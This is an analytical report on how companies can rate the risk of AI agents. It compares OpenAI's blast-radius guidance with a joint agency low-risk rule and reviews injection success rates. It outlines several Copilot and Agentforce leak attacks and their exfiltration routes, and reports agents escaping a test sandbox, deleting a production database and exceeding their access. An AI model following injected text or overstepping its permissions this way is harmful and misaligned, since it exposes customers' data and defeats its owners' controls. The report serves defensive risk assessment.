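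OpenAI does not explain how to combine the blast radius with the completed effect. One workable approach would be for the company to use the blast radius to decide how quickly to restrict the agent, and the completed effect to decide how much it has to repair and whom it has to notify. Investigators also need to interpret "what changed" broadly enough to include copied records, because copying leaves the original unchanged. Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI tells responders to verify whether data crossed the boundary.

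### The agencies' low-risk rule

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner cyber agencies, recommends that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would keep agents away from customer records. It also recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It asks companies to consider whether they need an agent at all, since simplifying or abolishing a tedious process may be safer than automating it.

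Their reasons fall into five classes of risk. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency and one of the six, listed these classes when it announced the guidance on 30 April (NSA, 2026). The examples in the table come from the guidance itself.

| Class | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Excessive access makes a single compromise much worse | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings instead of only its user's |
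| Design and configuration | A poor setup creates openings | An agent's permissions get one check at start-up, and an attacker exploits the outdated approval |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way or follows an attacker | An agent with the goal of keeping a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Failures spread between connected agents and tools | A malicious tool compromises one agent, and other agents trust what it sends them |
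| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents approve a wrong payment, and their separate logs do not show where the error began |

These are mostly causes of harm, so a company cannot use them to rank its agents, but they can help it find agents with more reach than they appear to have. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up account details. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component that the company connected without a thorough review. The agent relies on authorisation decisions stored at start-up, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the company has not properly separated its agents.

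An assessor who looked only at the support agent's permissions would have concluded that it could not affect refunds. OpenAI asks which systems and credentials can be reached through an agent, and a careful answer would include the billing agents. But a company that rates each deployment separately can easily overlook a connection between them.

The agencies expect agents to misbehave in unforeseen ways. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they want companies to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. For example, a company might let an agent archive customer records but not delete them, or hold its payments until the next morning. These measures slow work down every day, even when there is no attack. They also do little to limit disclosure, because a company cannot take back information that an outsider has read. A company that prioritises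 reversibility therefore has to restrict what an agent can read as well as what it can change.

### Expanding an agent's authority

OpenAI and the agencies agree on most practical matters. Both want companies to give agents only the access a task needs, use credentials that expire quickly and require independent approval for consequential actions. They also want companies to test agents against malicious input and plan how to stop them. OpenAI's guide does not conflict with a further point from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made in a blog post that New Business reprinted, that an agent is not ready for deployment if the company cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

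Recommendations differ on how much authority a company may give an agent once its controls appear to work. OpenAI recommends an "expansion gate". Before giving an agent more reach, the company documents credible ways the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. The company also confirms that someone has approved the additional authority and that monitoring and recovery still work. OpenAI does not rule out any type of task, so a company that met these conditions could move an agent from drafting replies to paying suppliers, with an independent check before any money leaves.

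The agencies also favour expanding an agent's scope in stages, using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend it and when to cut it back. But they tie their caution to the maturity of the whole field, which no company can bring about by improving its own controls. An agent that has handled customer records safely for a year would pass OpenAI's gate more easily than before, even though the records would be just as sensitive.

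The joint guidance is not entirely consistent on this point. It also advises on human approval for system resets and the deletion of critical records, neither of which is low-risk. The agencies may have meant this advice for organisations that will ignore the rule, or for occasional dangerous steps in otherwise harmless work. The rule may also describe only where to start, since their conclusion advises "beginning with" low-risk tasks.

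Two of the agencies have since leaned towards that last reading. In a statement of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and expand autonomy, privileges and scope as their confidence and assurance measures mature. The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August for organisations whose agents will have significant autonomy. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC tells them to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept before choosing controls. For higher-risk uses, it recommends technically enforced limits, human oversight, real-time monitoring and a named person or group responsible for the agent.

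That is close to OpenAI's position. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC counts the credentials available to an agent as part of the agent's potential "blast radius". But the NCSC has described its advice as a stopgap until formal guidance is ready, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified on 10 September, still contains the original rule that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

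OpenAI has a commercial interest in the question because it sells agents, and a rule that confined agents to low-risk tasks would shrink the market for them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents*, reported the launch of one such product in November. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its enterprise business doubled in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers*, 2026).

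The interest may also affect what OpenAI measures. A rating based on reach focuses on permissions, which the customer sets, and leaves out how easily an attacker can manipulate the model, which is largely up to OpenAI. Still, much of OpenAI's advice would lead customers to give agents less access, and the definitions work equally well for a competitor's product. The agencies have the opposite incentive, because the public may blame them for a serious breach but is unlikely to blame them if a company misses out on time savings.

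### Reach without probability

A company that ranks its agents by what they can do may focus on the wrong ones. Suppose its lawyers use an agent that searches a contract archive and never reads anything from outside the company. The worst outcome would cost $2 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. A second agent reads a public inbox. Its worst outcome would cost $100,000 and has a 20% chance of happening each year. The lawyers' agent ranks first by worst outcome, but its expected annual loss is $2,000, compared with $20,000 for the inbox agent.

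OpenAI's method arguably accounts for the difference. It recommends asking, for each deployment, which low-trust inputs can influence the agent's plan or choice of tools. The answer is obvious for the inbox agent, but the lawyers' agent may have no such inputs. OpenAI also describes the blast radius as the *plausible* scope and severity of the remaining harm, which allows some judgement of likelihood. But it gives no test of plausibility, so two assessors could disagree about whether a poisoned contract in the archive is plausible.

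A better defence is that the company does not know whether the 0.1% and 20% figures are right. It can quickly check an agent's permissions, but any estimate of the annual chance of compromise may be little more than a guess. Even if the estimates are right, the company has good reason to deal with the lawyers' agent first if a $2 million loss would bankrupt it. The case for ignoring likelihood is much weaker for a firm that could absorb either loss.

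Even rating impact takes more judgement than the definitions suggest. OpenAI provides no scale for comparing a leaked customer file with a locked account or a false payment, so a company has to create its own before it can decide which effect is the "most consequential". It also has to count repeated actions. If an agent can refund up to $50 without approval, and an attacker can trigger 2,000 refunds before anyone notices, the maximum completed effect is $100,000 rather than $50. A daily cap on refunds would lower that maximum.

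Companies also have to decide what counts as independent approval. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a human as well when the stakes are high. OpenAI is stricter: it allows a second model to flag doubtful actions but says such advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Its caution seems right, because agents that run on the same model and read the same injected text may all make the same mistake.

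The effective blast radius also depends on whether the controls work. In its July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate described a test in which OpenAI asked a combination of its models to complete a benchmark of hacking ability. The models were supposed to stay inside a test environment, but they gained internet access, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to look for the benchmark's solution.

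The episode shows that a capable model can reach systems that an assessor would have left off the list. An ordinary office agent would not necessarily do the same, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that normally restrict such activity. OpenAI recommends testing each boundary under realistic conditions, which will find controls that do not work but may miss unknown flaws. For an agent that can run code, a prudent company would estimate the harm twice, once with the agent's main control working and once without it.

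### What counts as low risk

The agencies' rule avoids many of these calculations, but to apply it, a company must first rate the impact of its agent's tasks to decide which are low-risk. The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they do not set a threshold for low risk.

The answer also depends on whether the company assesses the task before or after adding controls. If it does so before, the rule excludes the customer-case agent, because reading customer records is sensitive whatever the controls. If it does so after, the company could limit the agent to one record at a time, block its other ways of sending data and declare the remaining risk low. The rule would then permit roughly what OpenAI permits. The word "non-sensitive" suggests that the company should assess the task before adding controls, at least when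 the task involves personal data.

An agent can also cause harm while doing a task that seems harmless. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not reverse the removal. Hardly anyone would have classed gym bookings as high-risk, and no attacker was involved. The damage came from what the assistant could change. An assessment of its reachable surface might have caught the problem if it had included access that the gym never meant to give.

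The agencies could answer that a rule can be useful without a precise boundary. Most companies can recognise payroll, medical files and administrator accounts as sensitive without a scoring system, and a small firm may have nobody who can reliably estimate blast radius. For such a firm, a cautious default is probably safer than a detailed method applied badly. The ban on broad access would also rule out some agents whose tasks look harmless, including the patching agent that could write to every file.

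Companies that sell agents object that refusing them also has risks. In Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), its deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, warns that saying no leads employees to adopt agents without telling the security team, which then has no record of what the agents do. In its guide, OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. The concern is reasonable, though the guide contains no figures on how often this happens.

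The agencies could reply that a company can offer approved agents for low-risk work and block unapproved ones from connecting to its mailboxes and databases. That would deal with connectors that an administrator controls, but an employee could still paste a customer's file into a personal account, and the security team would then not know what the agent could reach or what it had done.

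## How often agents are compromised and whether it should count

Likelihood can greatly change an attack's risk score. In the matrix that Nassi and colleagues use, an attack with critical impact is rated Critical if it is very likely and Low if it is very unlikely. Ratings based on reach mostly leave out likelihood because they assume the compromise has already happened.

The choice between these approaches depends partly on whether a company can estimate likelihood. To estimate how often an agent that reads email will be compromised in a year, a company needs to know how many hostile messages reach the agent in that time and what share of them succeed. The six likelihood factors in the Gemini study give neither number. Model developers now publish attack success rates from tests, and security companies have begun to look for hostile text on the web.

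### Success rates in tests

Anthropic's results for its Claude models show how much an attack's success rate depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported the February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reported those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attackers' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
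| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

A company that saw only the coding result for Opus 4.6 might have thought the model was safe to control a desktop computer. The rate fell by almost two-thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which is the fair comparison. The table does not show that Opus 5 is 39 times safer than Opus 4.6, because Gray Swan ran a different test with far fewer attempts.

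Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios that tested it as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software. Zero successes in 129 trials is still statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, and that limit assumes that the scenarios resemble what attackers will try.

OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If those scores are the shares of attacks that failed, indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. The indirect score is the relevant one for an agent that reads customers' email.

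The results also depend on who writes the attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark in which attackers try to steal data or change systems while agents do office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says its attacks have succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which to its knowledge has not been breached in any other benchmark. A model that scores 0% on one benchmark may therefore still be vulnerable to better attacks. PromptArmor is a security company and benefits from finding high rates, just as developers benefit from publishing low ones.

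At the other extreme, Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test in which the attack always worked. Gibney had deliberately left the email summariser unguarded, so the result is a reason to add safeguards but a poor guide to how often attacks succeed against a product that has them.

All these rates go out of date quickly, because new models are released and attackers adapt. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was already reviewing newer Claude models by 11 November. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a threat that keeps changing as assistants automate more work and read more kinds of content.

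### Repeated attempts

A low success rate can still leave a company exposed, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
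|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Reducing the share of malicious emails that compromise an agent from 1% to 0.1% takes a developer a lot of work, but an attacker can cancel out the reduction by sending ten times as many emails.

Real attempts are rarely independent, however. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had carried a separate 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have had a 98% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and near certainty within 200. Their actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Assuming independence is just as misleading when using that result to estimate the success rate per attempt, because it gives 0.8%, far below the 17.8% that Anthropic measured.

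One possible explanation is that some attacks nearly always work and others almost never do. Suppose one wording in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 always fail, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of succeeding, while an attacker who picks at random each time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A company therefore needs to know whether a test repeated the same attack or varied it.

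Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts. Willison, who described the lethal trifecta, calls a filter that stops 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", because an attacker will look for the 1% that still work. He describes automated methods that repeatedly make small changes to an injection and check whether each one helps. This is a fair warning about a determined attacker who can test wordings on the same model in private, but it seems too harsh on filters used against pranks and mass mailings, whose senders may never find out what happened.

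Defenders can also learn. A company that notices the first few attempts can block the sender or switch the agent off, so that later attempts fail.

Compromises at different companies are not independent either. A malicious instruction that works on a popular model may work at thousands of firms on the same day, so an insurer that covered 1,000 of them could not treat them as 1,000 separate risks.

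### Attacks outside the laboratory

A company that knew how often attacks on its agent succeed would still need to know how many attacks to expect. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The researchers searched for typical phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. They needed the last two steps because most pages with such phrases were articles about prompt injection.

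Most of the genuine injections were pranks, advice on how to summarise the page, promotion of a business or attempts to keep AI systems away. One sent AI systems to a page that never finished loading. Only a few aimed to steal data, and the example Google discusses was a website author's experiment. Several other pages told the agent to delete every file on the user's computer, but Google thought these instructions were unlikely to work.

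Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the counts, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google expects the attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because agents are now more useful targets and attackers can automate their work.

The same month, Forcepoint, a company that sells protection against hostile web pages, reported its own findings in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten injections on live websites. One is a request for a $5,000 payment through PayPal, and another is a request to delete what looks like a backup folder. Several of the others are hard to take seriously, such as a request for a poem about corn and an instruction to insert the word "cows" into summaries. A request for a secret key may be part of a puzzle, because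 it includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition.

Sewani writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but documents no agent that obeyed. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) then blurred the distinction between attempted and successful attacks by saying that Google and Forcepoint had reported attacks on "production AI systems in the wild". Freestone, a Kiteworks executive, may well be right to argue for controls on access to data, but both companies had found hostile text on web pages, which is evidence of attempts, not of how many succeeded.

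*Fooling AI Agents* describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found in December 2025. The advertisement contained hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. The researchers knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on an ad-checking agent in use. Because defenders rarely see which injections succeed, the researchers rate severity by what the attacker intended. A company should therefore not count a "critical" rating as an incident.

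All three searches covered web pages, so a company whose agent reads customers' email can learn little from them about its own inbox. An attacker can email malicious text to a chosen company without putting it anywhere a search would find it.

Demonstrations by researchers are better evidence of what an attack can do to a real product. Freestone recounts how Noma Security got the AI assistant in Grafana, a system for monitoring software, to send customer records to an outside server. Grafana's assistant no longer has that flaw. Like EchoLeak and the attacks on Gemini, the demonstration can help a company estimate the impact of an attack, but not how often criminals carry one out.

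Confirmed losses include the takeovers of Instagram accounts, but public sources seldom include the number of similar agents that operated without incident over the same period. Rankings don't show the incident rate either, since excessive agency could be third on OWASP's list at almost any rate.

A warning from CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, might seem to be better evidence. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) reports that the agency described two kinds of incident in October. In one, agents that AI developers were testing went beyond their assigned tasks and read confidential records at Indian organisations. They got in through credentials the organisations had left exposed and overly broad cloud permissions. In the other, criminals used freely available AI tools to attack Indian organisations,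 and cut the time between breaking in and doing the final damage from days to a few hours.

Neither kind of case involved an outsider hijacking a company's own agent, so CERT-In's cases do not belong in a count of compromised agents. They do show how unreliable such a count could be. The organisations whose records the test agents read found out only because the developers told them, which a criminal would have had no reason to do.

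### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also cause harm when nobody has manipulated them. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, describes one such case as OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face. To find out how common such harm is, Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. The records came from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions of software failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 cases relevant to companies. They say an AI system did direct harm without an outside attacker in 188 of these.

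Deletion was the most common outcome, with 65 cases. In April 2026, a coding agent working in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, encountered a credential problem and then deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup, so some data was permanently lost. Other agents cost their owners money without breaking anything, including three cases that each involved a $47,000 bill from software stuck in a loop.

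The total of 188 is less reliable than these examples. Halamish and Tokarev also describe the same 188 as cases that directly involved corporate production environments, which is a different criterion. Their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218 and match neither 188 nor 344. The definition of harm by an agent is also broad. It includes stranded robotaxis and a leak of customer data from Sears, whose AI support service had left records in a publicly accessible database, a mistake a company could have made with any software.

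Both researchers work for Cyera, which sells data-security products, including one for controlling agents. Cyera benefits if companies worry about agents, although many of the cases come from public reports that anyone can check. The researchers believe the true total is much higher because companies can keep leaks and permission errors quiet. They are probably right, but nobody can tell from public records how much higher it is.

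The number of cases has also risen sharply. The study found only 27 between January and November 2025, then a jump from December, which it links to the spread of coding agents. If ten times as many companies used agents and ten times as many had accidents, each agent would be as safe as before. The study has no figures on use, so it cannot show whether agents became more dangerous, more companies used them, or people became more interested in reporting failures.

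Surveys can produce much more alarming numbers. The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, summarises a report by the security company SailPoint. According to that report, 80% of companies using agents had seen them behave unexpectedly, including by gaining unauthorised access. The 80% would include a company whose agent opened the wrong folder once as well as one whose agent leaked a customer database.

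Even so, the accidents strengthen the case for rating agents by what they can do. An agent that can delete a database and its backups can do the same damage whether it is following instructions in an attacker's email or has misread an error message. A likelihood estimate based only on attacks leaves out accidents, so it will be too low for any agent with destructive permissions.

### A rate per deployment

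None of this evidence shows how likely a particular kind of agent is to be compromised in a year. Multiplying the available numbers does not give an expected loss either. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average, and GPT-6 Sol apparently failed to resist 2.87% of indirect attacks. The product is about $169,000, but the 2.87% is a share of test attacks and the $5.89 million is an average among companies that had already had a breach.

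Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports the number of transcripts searched as well as the number of incidents found. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from security tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found a fourth among transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

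Three cases in 141,000 is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The first rate is more than 2,000 times the second, although the incidents are almost the same. Neither rate applies to an office agent, because all four incidents happened in security tests that had internet access by mistake, and nobody had manipulated the models.

For a usable rate, someone would have to follow a known group of agents over a known period and record:

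- how many agents were running and for how long, including those that had no incidents
- what each agent could read and do, and which controls were on
- how many hostile messages reached it, including those that failed
- how many of those messages led to an unauthorised action, under a single definition
- how likely the company was to notice such an action

The group of agents studied would have to be large. To show with 95% confidence that the annual incident rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 agent-years without an incident. A company with ten similar agents would need 30 years to collect that much data, and would replace the models many times in that period. Suppliers that run agents for thousands of customers could collect as much data in weeks, and insurers could ask for it as a condition of cover.

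Each company can measure how likely it is to notice an incident. It could send its agents harmless test injections until 50 have triggered a visible but safe action, then count how many of those the security team reports. If the team reports 20, it is missing 60%, so four recorded real incidents would suggest that about ten occurred. The estimate would be rough, since real attackers try harder to hide.

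Until better data exist, a company can check how wrong its guesses would have to be to change a decision. In the earlier comparison, the inbox agent had ten times the expected loss of the lawyers' agent. The lawyers' agent would have the larger expected loss if its annual chance of a loss were above 1% instead of the guessed 0.1%, or if the inbox agent's were below 2% instead of the guessed 20%. No published evidence rules out an error of that size, so a company should not rank the two agents on those percentages alone.

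The company can be much more confident about whether outsiders can put text in front of an agent, because it can check the agent's inputs, so that part of likelihood should count. An agent that reads a public inbox should rank as though an attack will eventually get through, since even a 0.1% chance per attempt may become a 63% chance over 1,000 attempts. The lawyers' agent can rank lower for attacks if nothing from outside reaches its archive, but the company still has to consider what the agent could destroy by accident.

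## Data disclosure and how much of it can be undone

To rank its agents by the harm they could do, a company has to compare very different harms, such as a leaked customer file, a deleted database and a locked account. Staff can restore a database from a backup or reopen an account, but they cannot make an outsider forget what they have read. However, some leaks do little harm, and a company can prevent much of the damage from others if it acts quickly. A simple rule that ranks disclosure first because it is permanent fits the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to put reversibility ahead of efficiency, but it does not account for these differences between leaks.

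### Five conditions for a leak

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for an agent to leak a secret to an attacker. The agent must have access to the secret (S), something must trigger the malicious behaviour (T), and the agent must have the authority to propose or take an action (A). There must also be a permitted way for the data to leave (E) and an adversary who can receive or decode the result (R). The paper writes this as S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R, where ∧ means "and".

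The table applies the conditions to the agent that drafts replies to customers, in the version that can also fetch web pages.

| Condition | How the agent meets it | How the company could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | It can read every customer's record | Limit it to the record of a verified sender |
| Trigger | Its model may follow text in an email | Keep outsiders' text away from the model |
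| Authority | It can fetch a web page without asking | Remove the web tool, or have an employee approve each full address |
| Way out | The network allows requests to any server | Allow only a short list of servers |
| Recipient | The attacker reads the log of their own server | The company has little control over this |

Matsuoka notes that preventing a trigger requires judging what text means or where it came from, and these judgements may be incomplete. Limits enforced outside the model are more dependable.

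Matsuoka wrote the analysis for hidden compromise, in which someone plants a dormant rule in an agent's model, memory or settings and a later message activates it. The paper's main scenario is an attack of this kind that destroys data across many agents, but Matsuoka found no public record of a complete example up to 5 August 2026. The five conditions apply equally to a simple injected email, which supplies the instruction and the trigger together. Deleting the email may end a simple injection, but a dormant rule stays in the agent's memory until someone removes it.

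Each condition is either true or false, and multiplying guesses about their probabilities would be a mistake because the conditions tend to occur together. A tool that sends email, for example, provides both the authority to act and a way for data to leave. A company that gave each condition a 50% chance and multiplied them would arrive at a 3% chance of a leak, which would be too low.

Willison's lethal trifecta is a shorter version of the same idea. His *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* applies it to an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that combined private data, malicious text and a way to get the data out. Three conditions are easier to remember than five, but the longer list treats authority as a separate condition, which is where an approval step would go.

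Agents can also disclose data without an attacker, which neither list covers. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that AI agents had put more than 13,000 images in public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. No outsider had to trigger this or arrange to receive the images, so a company also needs to check where its agents save their work and who can see it.

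### Leaks from Copilot and Agentforce

Researchers have repeatedly met all five conditions in Microsoft and Salesforce products. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files, and Copilot Studio lets companies build their own agents. Salesforce's Agentforce agents work with its customer database. In every case in the table, the attacker needed no account at the target company.

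| Case | Data within reach | Way out | What had to happen next | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025) | Anything in Copilot's context | A web address containing the data | An employee asked Copilot an ordinary question | May 2025 |
| ShareLeak (Copilot Studio, 2026) | Customer data | Email | The agent processed a form | Official fix from Microsoft |
| PipeLeak (Agentforce, 2026) | Sales leads | Email | The agent processed a form | Patch from Salesforce |
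| SalesBleed (Agentforce, 2026) | Company names, deal sizes and other customer fields | Lookups of internet addresses | The agent processed a form | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026) | Confidential data the employee could read | Three separate routes | Copilot retrieved an email while answering a request | November 2026 for two routes |

The EchoLeak attack needed only one crafted email, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*. The email got past Microsoft's filter for injected text and its removal of suspicious links. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs, which discovered the attack, contacted Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had a fix ready by April but found further vulnerabilities in May, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. Microsoft had first tried to block the attack's routes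 through each affected app, but this failed because the model behaved unpredictably and there were so many possible routes.

The next two cases began with forms that anyone could fill in. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) credits Capsule Security with discovering both. In ShareLeak, text in a SharePoint form made an agent send customer data to an attacker's email address. In PipeLeak, text in a form for prospective customers made an agent email out sales leads. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Salesforce have fixed the problems.

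Customers had a better chance of hearing about ShareLeak than about PipeLeak, because Microsoft gave ShareLeak an entry in the public catalogue of flaws. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) dates the entry to 22 January. Capsule called such an entry "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in a platform for building agents, according to the news site Claw Times. Salesforce had published neither an entry nor an advisory for PipeLeak when Capsule announced its findings, so a company that relied on the catalogue would have missed it.

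### Closing one exit at a time

Salesforce has had to deal with attacks through the same entry point more than once. After researchers at Noma reported an attack called ForcedLeak in 2025, Salesforce stopped Agentforce from sending output to untrusted web addresses (Infosecurity Magazine, *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*). PipeLeak took the data out by email instead. SalesBleed then got around the web-address check by using the lookups that convert a website's name into a numerical address (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*).

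Microsoft's experience is similar. On 3 December, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three new ways of getting data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by researchers at the security company Cato Networks. Tamilselvan (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft Through Emails*, describes all three:

- Microsoft restricted which images an employee's browser could load, but one of its own trusted services made a separate request to the attacker's server.
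- Copilot saved a file containing a link, and a background process contacted the attacker's server one to eight minutes after the conversation ended. Nobody had to open the file.
- Copilot's tool for running code sent data straight to an outside server, although Microsoft describes the tool as cut off from the network.

An employee watching the conversation would have been unlikely to notice the second route. Security reviewers could also easily miss it, because one component talked to the employee and a different one contacted the outside server.

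In Matsuoka's terms, these fixes mostly removed one exit and left the secret and the trigger in place. The company and its suppliers have to find every exit, because an attacker needs only one. Taking away Copilot's access to the secret prevents leaks through any exit, including those nobody has found, but Copilot is useful largely because it can read an employee's email and files.

The trade-off is easier for narrower agents. Zenity, which discovered SalesBleed, used its injected text to request company names and deal sizes, but pointed out that it could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach. An agent that sorts enquiries from a public form may need to see the new enquiry and a list of sales regions, but it probably doesn't need every existing customer's account.

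### Whether criminals have used these attacks

Nobody has publicly confirmed a victim of the five attacks. Microsoft said attackers had not exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. It also listed ShareLeak as not exploited, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. However, neither suppliers nor discoverers can see every leak, and victims may have no reason to look for one because the original data stays in place.

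OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* appears to misreport the researchers' demonstrations of ShareLeak and PipeLeak as thefts. This entry in the organisation's incident monitor classes both as realised harm and says that data left the companies, but it is machine-written and names no victim. A company that counts incidents should not include it.

Criminals want this kind of data. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, investigated an attack in which intruders got into Salesforce accounts and queried the records directly, mainly sales opportunities, support cases, tasks, leads, contacts and customer accounts. PipeLeak and SalesBleed could expose much the same records. The attack does not show how often criminals would use an agent to get them.

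### What a company can take back

How much of a disclosure a company can undo depends mainly on whether it can make the data useless.

| What leaked | What the company can do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Password or access token | Replace or revoke it | Anything the attacker did with it first |
| One-time sign-in code | Let it expire, and end any session it opened | Anything the attacker did in that session |
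| Payment card number | Ask the bank to cancel the card | Disputes and inconvenience for the customer |
| Sales forecast | Change plans or prices | A rival's advantage until the forecast is out of date |
| Home address or medical history | Warn the person and offer help | The outsider's knowledge, possibly for life |
| Trade secret | Ask a court to stop a rival from using it | The secrecy that gave it value |

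Credentials are therefore the easiest data to neutralise, but they can be the most dangerous until that happens. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which required one click and could reach sign-in codes, email messages and meeting details. A sign-in code expires within minutes, but an attacker who uses it before then can take over the account.

Replacing credentials only works if the company knows which ones leaked. A mailbox may contain years of passwords that colleagues sent each other and keys for services that nobody remembers. If the log records that an agent searched the mailbox but not which messages it retrieved, the company has to replace every credential that might have been there. Undoing the disclosure this way can disrupt work and lock some people out for a while.

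The company can sometimes get the recipient to promise that the data has been deleted. This is useful when an agent has emailed a file to the wrong supplier, which has a contract to protect and little use for the file. A thief's promise gives very little assurance, because the company cannot check for other copies. Removing a screenshot from a public repository stops new visitors from seeing it, but people may already have copied it.

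### What makes a disclosure severe

The harm from a leak depends largely on how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns, whether it includes working credentials, and how long the leak continues before someone notices.

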